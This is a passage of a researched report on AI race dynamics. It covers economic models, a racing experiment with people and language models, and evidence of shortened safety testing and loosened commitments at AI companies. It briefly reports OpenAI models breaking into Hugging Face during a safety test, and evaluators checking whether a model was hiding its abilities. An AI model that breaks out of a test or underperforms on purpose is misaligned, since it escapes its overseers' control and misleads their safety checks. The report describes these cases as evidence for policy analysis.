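The cancellation depends on the assumption that the race is already under way and the rival will deploy whatever the first state does, so waiting makes no one safer. If the rival's choice is still open, the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal. Suppose that if the state waits, there is a chance *q* that its rival waits too, in which case nobody deploys and both get 0. Waiting is then worth −100 × (1 − *q*), which is better than the −30 from deploying if *q* is above 70%. With the larger catastrophe, waiting is worth −1,000 × (1 − *q*), which is better than −930 if *q* is above just 7%.

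This is also how Tan reconciles his result with a more hopeful one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. As he describes their work, they study the stage before a race begins and find that mutual restraint is stable if the harm from losing control outweighs the advantage of going first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, writing in 2025, do not think a full race to AGI has begun. If they are right, Tan's model describes a situation that states should avoid, and warnings could still help them avoid it.

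Warnings can backfire if each state thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a state gives its own AI an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. In the example with a catastrophe cost of 500, the advantage of going first rises from 70 to 120, because the state believes going first also makes a catastrophe less likely. If the cost is 5,000, the advantage rises to 570. Tan calls this increase the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the feared disaster. The officials most worried about AI could therefore be in the greatest hurry, if they trust their own engineers more than the other side's.

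Tan also expects a limited AI disaster to change little unless governments respond by changing the payoffs, although some people hope that such a disaster would make governments more cautious. He suggests heavy liability for unsafe deployment and an agreement to share the gains. But this forecast also assumes that the rival will not hold back. An accident that visibly frightened both governments might raise each one's estimate of *q*, and the example shows how much that could matter.

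### When a moratorium serves a country's own interest

Opponents of a ban on superintelligence often argue that no country could safely keep one while its rival continued development. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made this argument by citing the Chinese company Alibaba, which has a plan for superintelligence and more than $53 billion to invest in it. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) respond by working out when a purely selfish state would pause.

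In one model, two states each choose to race or pause. Pausing means taking every precaution, which slows a state down but doesn't rule out winning. The winner's AI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if the winner raced, and no chance if it paused. When the two states are equally capable and fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, a state that races against a pausing one wins 82% of the time.

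A safe win is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, a rival's safe win is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. *C* is then the difference in value between defeat and catastrophe, divided by the difference between victory and defeat. The table gives the values of *C* above which a state does better by pausing, calculated from the paper's formulas for two equally capable states.

| Conditions | Pausing pays if the rival pauses | Pausing pays even if the rival races |
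|---|---|---|
| Little uncertainty, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| More uncertainty, winner takes all | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Little uncertainty, a safe loss is worth 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if *C* is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, so each pauses only if it trusts the other to do so. Above 8.9, each would pause even without trust. Uncertainty helps because it makes a state that cuts corners less sure of winning. In the second row, such a state beats a pausing rival only 68% of the time.

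A state that is behind is harder to stop. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states chose the same policy, with little uncertainty and the winner taking all. The leader pauses once *C* is above 1.4, even if its rival races. The other state keeps racing until *C* reaches 3.6, because cutting corners gives it its best chance of winning. If a warning persuaded both governments that *C* was 2, only the leader would pause. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion", and it is close to what American critics of a pause fear. Above 3.6, both states would pause, and the leader would do so without having to trust its rival.

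The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Those affiliations don't affect the algebra, but the 15% is a judgement based on surveys that did not measure the risk of racing. The claim that governments are coming to see a higher *C* is less convincing. Much of the evidence for it dates from 2023 and 2024, including open letters, polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain. A government can sign a declaration on AI risk and still want to win the race, as American policy in 2026 suggests.

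### A race in which rivals can respond

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state chooses only once. Real governments would watch each other for years, and either could speed up if the other did. Fudenberg and Koh model this kind of race in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Their players are firms, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, the danger depends on how far the most capable system is ahead of safety research. A leader that waits for safety research to catch up therefore reduces the danger for everyone, at least until its rival catches up with it, whereas waiting achieves nothing in Tan's model.

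Whether firms race depends on how the risk of disaster compares with the profit growth they would give up by slowing to the pace of safety research. If they slow down together, each loses some of its own growth but suffers less from its rival's progress. If the risk is lower than this net loss, lasting restraint breaks down because either firm would do better to race. A firm that slows down alone loses more. If the risk is higher than that larger loss, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent all-out racing is not an equilibrium.

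Between these two levels, racing and restraint are both stable. This range can be wide, and in one of the paper's examples the upper limit is twice the lower one. Believing the danger is greater can move firms into this range, but whether they race then depends on what they expect of each other. They can keep to a slower pace if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up.

Hidden progress weakens that threat. When the danger is in the middle range, firms can sustain restraint only if the gap between building a model and revealing it is short. When the danger is above the upper limit, they can sustain it however long the gap is.

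The results may not carry over to states that fear conquest. In the model, neither firm can put the other out of business for good, and the one that falls behind still earns something. A state that expected losing to mean permanent subjection would have more reason to cheat, or to suspect its rival of cheating. But a state that cared about its citizens' lives would have more reason to hold back than a firm that counts only its lost profits. The model does not show which of these differences matters more.

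### The beliefs a persuader would have to change

Campaigners usually try to change beliefs about the probability of disaster, and this can have a large effect. For the equally capable states in the first row of the Roussel table, if racing always gives the same gain in speed and officials think a racing winner has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, *C* has to be at least 6.8 before pausing is the better response to a pausing rival. That threshold falls to 1.6 if they think the chance is 15%, and to 0.3 at 30%. But experts don't agree on a figure that campaigners could give officials. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, but also a review from the same year that found it hard to be very confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The warning also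 has to cover a country's own AI, because an official who concludes only that Chinese AI is dangerous has a new reason to hurry.

Doubts about the value of winning could slow a race even among officials who don't fear losing control. They might think that spies would soon wipe out any lead, or agree with the political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligence. In the Roussel table, raising the value of a safe loss from 0 to 0.3 halves the *C* at which two states can sustain a pause. Tan's model requires much more. In the example with a catastrophe cost of 500, the state that deploys second would have to get about 48% of the prize to keep the pressure to go first from causing deployment earlier than is best for the two states together.

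Trust in the rival's restraint matters most when the states are in a stag hunt, and a campaign in one country can build only part of that trust. American officials who come to fear AI still need to know whether Chinese officials fear it too, and Chinese officials need to know the same about them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that pessimism about the rival can be self-fulfilling, as in a security dilemma. They recommend verification and penalties for cheating, though inspections can expose secrets that a government wants to keep. They do not say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

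Warnings about AI's power could make generals as well as investors want it, since a system able to overpower humanity might also overpower an enemy's army. Rendall and colleagues note that officials who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are likely to underestimate the danger of losing control of it, but may also be less likely to start a war to keep a rival from building it.

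## Laboratory experiments on falling behind and taking risks

Economic models of a race show what competitors would do if they worked out their best moves. Researchers can study what people actually do by having volunteers race each other for small sums of money. The main experiment of this kind takes its rules from a model in which a company that cuts corners on safety endangers only itself.

### A race in which reckless teams bear their own risk

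Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) set out this model in *To regulate or not*. Two teams develop AI over many rounds, earning a small profit in each, and the first to finish wins a large prize. In each round a team works either safely or unsafely. Unsafe work is faster and saves the cost of precautions, but a team that always works unsafely has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. If it works unsafely in half the rounds, the probability is *p*/2.

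The teams copy whichever others are doing well instead of calculating their best strategy, and they sometimes make mistakes. Modelling teams this way is called evolutionary game theory, and it shows which habits spread through an industry.

Suppose the prize is close and dwarfs the profits along the way, and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast. Two comparisons then matter:

1. If all teams work unsafely, they win prizes 1.5 times as often as if all work safely, but keep them only with probability 1 − *p*. Safety therefore earns them more on average if 1.5 × (1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means *p* is above 33%.
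2. Suppose a team meets safe and unsafe rivals equally often. A safe team gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, 1.5 times as fast, if it avoids a setback. Safe habits spread only if 0.5 is more than 1.5 × 1.5 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* is above 78%.

| Chance of a setback | What earns teams most on average | What spreads by copying | Effect of enforcing safety |
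|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work | May do harm |
| 33% to 78% | Safe work | Unsafe work | Helps |
| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work | None |

With five teams, the range in which regulation helps extends to 94%, because a single reckless team can take the prize from all the careful ones. In the model, a team that an inspector catches working unsafely loses its profit for that round, but this penalty makes almost no difference when the prize is so much larger. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators in a short race need to control speed.

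If the prize is very distant, the profits in each round matter more, and teams can take too little risk rather than too much. With the paper's usual costs and no inspections, teams that start safely and then copy their rival tend to displace reckless teams once *p* is above 25%, even though unsafe work would earn more on average until *p* reached 50%. Han and colleagues would encourage more risk-taking when *p* is between 25% and 50%.

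They use "harm" to mean lower average earnings for the developers, not counting customers or bystanders, so the 33% threshold doesn't show how much danger a society should accept. They also tried a version in which one team's setback wipes out its rival's earnings as well. This hardly changed the results for a short race, because a team that has already lost the prize has few earnings left to lose, but that reasoning wouldn't apply to a disaster that killed people.

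In the model, every team is also equally likely to compete with every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) dropped this assumption in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. In their simulations, unsafe work became much less common when a few firms competed with many others and most firms competed with only a few. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a small number of well-connected firms.

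### Racing for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned the model into a game for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Each played a company racing an anonymous stranger for "technological supremacy".

In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. They then saw each other's choice, position and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it averaged nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned up to 2.4 points a round, and Unsafe always earned more than Safe.

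Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which meant losing all their points from the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing those points.

The table shows a player's average earnings in points if both players make the same choice in every round.

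| Player's choice, rival's choice | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe, Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe, Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Safe, Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With a 10% maximum, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. The other two columns are stag hunts, but players could change their choice from round to round, which made it harder to keep choosing Safe. Against a rival who always chose Safe, one Unsafe move was enough to win the whole prize.

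### The predictions that failed

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that players would choose Safe more often with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, and that players' willingness to gamble would affect how often they chose Unsafe. Both predictions failed. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. Their willingness to gamble, which the researchers measured beforehand with six coin-flip bets, did not predict their choices.

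One possible reason is that the higher maximum did little to discourage a single Unsafe move. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chose Safe, one Unsafe move carried a 7% risk of a setback with the 60% maximum and earned 103 points on average. With the 90% maximum, the risk was 10% and the average was 99 points. Always choosing Safe earned an average of about 59 points.

The researchers later added the group with a 10% maximum, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This was significantly more often than in the other two groups in a simple comparison, but the difference was not significant in regressions that controlled for age, sex, nationality and willingness to gamble. The groups also played at different times, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group, so the lower risk may not explain the difference.

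Players also did not behave as the theory predicted. When teams copy success closely, the evolutionary model predicts that unsafe play almost disappears at 90%, because only winners and tied players can suffer a setback, so it pays to stay half a step behind a reckless rival. In a nine-round race, a player who did so would collect about 17 points, compared with 7 for keeping level. Most players either didn't notice this or didn't want to lose.

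### Rivals' moves and race position

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that 338 participants made from the second round on. These findings are exploratory. Searching through data can turn up patterns that arose by chance, so they need to be tested in a new experiment.

The clearest pattern was that players followed their rivals. If a player would otherwise have had an even chance of choosing Unsafe, seeing the rival choose it in the previous round raised that chance to between 65% and 70%, depending on the regression. In the type of regression the researchers had preregistered, the chance rose only to about 57%, and the increase narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). That regression allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, and these differences between pairs may account for part of the apparent copying.

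The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one regression, being one step further behind raised a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%, and the effect was barely significant (*p* = 0.048). It was not significant when the regression left out the player's first-round choice (*p* = 0.113). Both estimates apply only when both players had just chosen Safe. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates instead suggest that players who were ahead were more likely to choose it again.

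A player's position is also hard to interpret because it depends on their own earlier choices. Unsafe moves put people in front, so the leaders include many who preferred Unsafe from the start. An experimenter could avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen players a head start. Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment doesn't establish that falling behind makes people take more risks. The effect is plausible, though, since the earlier tournament experiments they review found that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win.

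### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the same game against copies of themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han were among the co-authors. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | 17% |
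| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano (OpenAI) | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, 3.5-Flash-Lite and 3.1-Flash-Lite (Google) | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but people's choices depended mainly on the rival's last move, which had little influence on the model. Several other models' choices depended much more on the size of the risk than people's did. Gemini-3-Flash always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10%, but only 54% of the time when it was 90%. Claude Opus 5 went from almost always choosing Unsafe at 10% to almost never at 90%.

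People also played in more varied ways than Claude Opus 5. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play and found human examples of all eleven, but Claude Opus 5's races all fell into two.

When the models' instructions described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the share of Unsafe choices rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In people, measured willingness to gamble made no difference to how often they chose Unsafe.

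It's unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a full comprehension test only to another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. They call their findings exploratory, and most of the seven models in the main comparison are small, cheap versions.

These differences could matter if executives or officials ask AI whether to delay a release. Two companies with the same problem might get opposite advice because they use different models, and a model might advise a chief executive who describes himself as bold to act boldly. If many companies used the same model, they could all make the same mistake. But Pham and colleagues had the models play the game themselves, and a model might advise a person to be more careful than it was in the game.

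### What carries over to companies and states

Nobody in the experiment could lose more than a few pounds. People with a career or a country at stake might be far more careful, or more desperate to catch up. Companies and governments also make decisions through boards, lawyers and committees, which may restrain a reckless leader or push a cautious one to take more risks.

The risk in the game was also private, whereas the labs in Gan's model share it. Players in the experiment bore all of the risk they created and still chose Unsafe more than half the time, which is not encouraging for races where others bear some of it. But a player who fell behind was safe from setbacks, while a company that loses a real race could still be harmed by a disaster the winner caused. If that disaster were bad enough, people might hold back more than the players did for £2.

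Players could not talk, make an agreement or call in a regulator, although companies and states can do all three. The experiment therefore cannot show whether an agreement or a regulator would stop one unsafe move from leading to another. Fernández Domingos and Han want to test monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns in later versions of the game.

The failed prediction about risk suggests that campaigners may need to do more than tell competitors about the danger. This evidence is limited because the registered comparison was between two high risks and the players already knew the exact odds. Campaigns usually try to convince people of a danger they doubt or have never considered, which the experiment did not test. If the pattern of following rivals holds up, competitors may also need to see each other being careful. A report that one company has skipped its safety tests could lead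 others to do the same, even if they all agree about the danger.

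## Safety spending, testing time and release dates at AI companies

Since 2025, several news reports have accused AI companies of cutting their safety tests short to keep up with rivals. The economic models predict this, but the companies publish few figures that could confirm it. None publishes a safety budget, and outsiders learn about testing mostly from unnamed employees, lawsuits and the small organisations that test models before release.

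### How long testers get

Many claims about shrinking safety tests go back to a single Financial Times report of April 2025. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, the newspaper reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days with new models, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and that testers also had fewer resources. Other outlets, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), repeated the Financial Times's claim without adding new evidence.

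The figures compare the time some testers got in 2025 with the schedule for one model two years earlier, so they do not give a percentage cut either. OpenAI replied that it still prioritized safety, through automated tools and tests of near-final models. Even its own staff may not have had full information. A former employee told the newsletter Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed", and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises.

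Outside evaluators have publicly made similar complaints. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, received an earlier version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before release, so its results might not hold for the version customers got. It also tested the later models o3 and o4-mini "in a relatively short time", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR used only simple scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task) and thought more effort would bring out higher scores. A hurried test can therefore make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

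Testing improved in some ways after that. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls the evaluation "a big step forward". An automated review of the model's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was probably not hiding its abilities. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. This kind of access may matter more than another week of tests.

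Complaints about testing time returned a year later, when Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that some testers were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios did not give the number of testers or name the companies. Testers also often had to share one connection to the model, with a cap on usage, so they could not test for all of the time they were given.

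Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that companies give evaluators access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side". Evaluators may therefore complain less in public than they would like to, which is a reason to treat their praise with some caution. In October 2026, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that OpenAI had fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account. If he is right, outsiders will find it harder to learn how long the next tests take.

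The number of days a model is tested before release is also becoming a worse measure of safety. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that a badly behaved model can already do harm during training or internal tests, and some evaluators want outside testing to start at that stage. A company that started outside testing that early might run a short final test and still be more careful than its rivals.

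More time would not solve the scientific problems either. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to get results that mean much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford who studies evaluations, said that results become less reliable as testers move from single models to systems of several models that act on their own. A developer could learn less from a three-week test of such a system in 2026 than from one of a chatbot in 2023.

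### What companies spend on safety

Epoch AI, an AI research institute, has estimated how Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, using figures that the news site The Information reported near the end of the year. About 42% went on computing power for developing models, 28% on running them for customers, and 30% on staff and everything else. These totals must include Anthropic's spending on safety, but nobody outside the company can separate it from the rest. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026, but Epoch's breakdown of those accounts has no line for safety either.

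The 5% of computing power that Gan's model allocates to safety research therefore can't be checked against any company's figure. It would also matter whether such a figure was an amount or a share. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and this spending was growing fourfold each year. If Anthropic doubled its spending on computing power for safety research each year, safety's share would still halve each year. An executive could then truthfully report record safety spending even though safety's share was the lowest it had ever been.

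Counting safety staff is the most obvious substitute for a safety budget. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, or a few hundred people. This is a columnist's rough estimate, and any count depends on who qualifies. For example, an engineer who trains a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions could count as safety or product staff.

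Job advertisements can be counted more exactly, but they are less relevant. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) classifies the vacancies that the leading developers were advertising in early March 2026.

| Share of open jobs | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
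| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Many of the new sales jobs were technical posts helping customers adopt AI. The two companies were devoting more of their recruitment to sales, as one would expect given their rapid revenue growth. But the analysis does not separate safety research from other research, so it can't show whether safety's share of recruitment fell. Denain and Hutcheson also warn that vacancies are an unreliable measure of staff numbers, since one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none, and a team with 20 vacancies may be large and growing or may not exist yet.

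Some of the vacancies were for safety work. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reports that AI companies were trying to strengthen their safety teams as models became more powerful, and that OpenAI was offering $295,000 to $445,000 a year for a specialist in biological and chemical risks. A company that had stopped caring about those risks would be unlikely to offer that much, but it could still be hiring much faster for work on more capable models.

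A third substitute is what the companies publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, up to the end of 2025. The analysis used a Google language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, and counted it as safety work if that was more likely than not. It then fitted a statistical trend for each company. The share of safety work rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind, but fell steadily at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety.

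This result is surprising, but there are good reasons to treat it cautiously. A short blog post counts as much as a year-long project, and OpenAI seems to be more selective than Anthropic about what it posts. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, so two or three more in a year could change its trend. The analysis suggests that Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as before while its product teams publish more. Titles also provide limited information for classifying research, and a company might not publish its most worrying safety findings.

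### Releases that rivals may have hurried

On 1 December 2025, about two weeks after Google released its Gemini 3 model, Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red". He called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay work on advertising and on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Google had its own code red three years earlier, when ChatGPT appeared to threaten its search business, according to Fortune (2025). The memo is good evidence that a rival's launch can move staff and computing power within weeks. But competition with Google also delayed OpenAI's work on agents, which can do more damage than a chatbot that only talks.

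It is less clear whether the code red also changed a release date. Chelsea Sun (2025), citing The Verge's unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had moved the release of GPT-5.2 from later in December to the 9th. The company released it on the 11th. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped but was "not the reason it is coming out this week". According to *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025), some customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished it before the memo.

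Both accounts could be true, since a company can bring forward the launch of a finished model. Neither shows that OpenAI dropped a safety test. Simo said on launch day that the model was safer than earlier ones on "pretty much every dimension", but an executive would be expected to say that. Settling the matter would require knowing which tests OpenAI had planned for the later date and whether it completed them before the earlier one.

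The accusation about GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is more serious. Families who blame ChatGPT for a relative's death allege that Altman moved the release to 13 May after learning that Google planned to present its Gemini model on 14 May, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. In one of these cases, Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that he personally overruled his safety team and squeezed months of testing into one week. A lawyer in an earlier case, brought by the family of Adam Raine, told Fortune (2025) that the trial would examine whether OpenAI had rushed a dangerous product to win the AI race.

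Legal complaints contain only one side's claims. IBTimes UK reports, however, that OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for dangerous abilities, later acknowledged that the process had been squeezed. That carries more weight because it comes from inside the company. If the dates are also right, OpenAI hurried its tests to gain a one-day lead. Such a short lead would win little of the first-mover advantage in Choi and colleagues' model, so OpenAI was probably seeking attention.

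It is harder to say whether more testing would have saved anyone. To protect a lonely user, the tests would have had to include long, emotional conversations, and OpenAI would have had to act on the results. A few more months spent checking whether GPT-4o could help make a weapon would not have helped that user.

Witnesses in the spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI testified about how the company treated its own safety procedures. Mira Murati, its former technology chief, said under oath that Altman once told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Shivon Zilis, a former board member, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling it, according to Khaleej Times'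 *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

Both witnesses may be biased, since Murati now runs a competing company and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Murati's testimony still deserves some weight because she gave it under oath and said she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive. It is evidence of an attempt to get around a safety check, but it does not show that competition with a rival was the reason. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the verdict does not settle the point about the safety board, because Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

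Altman's testimony fits the economic models better. In Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he defends the move to a for-profit structure as the only way to raise enough money. A long delay will cost a developer that depends on investors more than it would cost a charity.

### When caution attracts customers

Armstrong and colleagues treat every precaution as a loss of speed, but some precautions may also attract customers. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Over the next few days Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

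The chart shows that a company can gain users by refusing something on principle, but not how many of them stayed or paid, or whether their money made up for the lost government work. The new users were probably not rewarding careful testing, since Claude became more popular only a week after Anthropic loosened its written policy on delaying dangerous models.

Customers can't see whether a developer spent an extra two weeks testing a model, though they can see a public dispute with the Pentagon. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that buyers cannot judge most of a model's abilities for themselves and use published test scores as a guide. If those scores mostly measure coding and reasoning, a developer gets little credit for work that prevents a rare disaster. It may get more for preventing harms that users and courts notice. OpenAI promoted GPT-5.2's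 better handling of self-harm and emotional dependence while several families were suing the company. Market pressure might therefore make chatbots safer for teenagers without slowing the development of dangerous systems.

### Separating competition from other causes

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has warned that "race conditions" can lead to reckless decisions. Executives who blame the race have an interest in doing so, because it makes their own choices look unavoidable. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies brought the race on themselves by holding up regulation for years.

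Even if the tests did get shorter, competition is only one possible reason. Each explanation would leave somewhat different traces.

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Tests get shorter when a rival launches or is about to | Allegations about GPT-4o, and a disputed date for GPT-5.2 |
| Automation | Less time, but as many tests and as many faults found | OpenAI says it relies partly on automated tools |
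| Smaller steps between models | Short tests for updates, long ones for new generations | GPT-5.2 came out less than a month after GPT-5.1 |
| Scarce computing power | Smaller tests whenever computers are short, whatever rivals do | Outside testers run into usage caps |
| Evaluators' weak position | Outsiders lose time but employees do not | Access is voluntary, but the Financial Times reported short tests for staff too |

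The cost of testing has also risen for reasons largely unrelated to rivals. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp builds tests, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test, in which models would attack flaws not yet made public. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would have to bid for it against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Several of these causes are also hard to separate from competition. A company may release small updates every month because its rivals do. It may be short of computers for testing because it is using them to train the next model before its rivals do. A researcher who compared only small updates with each other, and only periods when computers were equally scarce, would miss these indirect effects and underestimate the role of competition. Ignoring differences in update size and scarcity would overestimate it,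 because all their effects would be attributed to competition.

Surprise launches by rivals can help researchers estimate at least the direct effect of competition on testing time. Suppose a company normally tests an update for 20 days, but tests for only 12 when a rival has just released something unexpectedly good. Suppose also that, over the same months, it cut testing from 20 days to 18 for products that the rival does not compete with. Something other than the rival, such as a chip shortage, probably explains two of the eight lost days, and competition is the most likely reason for the other six. A single launch would be weak evidence, because the company might have planned an unusually simple update that month, but the same pattern after ten launches at several companies would be hard to explain in any other way.

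Nobody has published such a comparison. Dave and colleagues explain that this kind of research is difficult because it concerns what companies would have done in other circumstances, and experimental data is often missing. They instead simulate six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, investors and 51 groups of customers. They use the simulation to suggest hypotheses and do not claim that it predicts what real companies will do.

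AI companies already have most of the data needed to study testing time and release dates. For each model, a researcher would need the planned and actual release dates, the date the final version was ready, and the days and computing power each group of testers got. Dave and colleagues note that aviation and drug trials have mandatory disclosure, independent audits and incident reports. The White House accord is voluntary, but its auditors could ask for the AI companies' testing and release records. Staffing would be easier to study because Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job advertisements. Researchers could count the safety jobs advertised before and after a rival's launch without either company's permission.

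## Company promises to slow down, and whether they hold

In some of the economic models, a developer can slow its rivals by committing to caution, but only if they believe it will keep its word. OpenAI and Anthropic have made such commitments in writing, and since 2025 both have made them depend partly on what competitors do.

OpenAI's charter includes an unusual early promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). To act on it, OpenAI would have to trust the rival, so the promise does little for companies that suspect each other.

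Anthropic originally promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up with them, according to PC Gamer. The promise did not depend on what anyone else did, although Anthropic kept the right to revise the policy.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

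A rival can loosen these requirements. If another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", OpenAI wrote on its blog in April 2025. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

1. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge that it is making the change.
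3. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to back this up.

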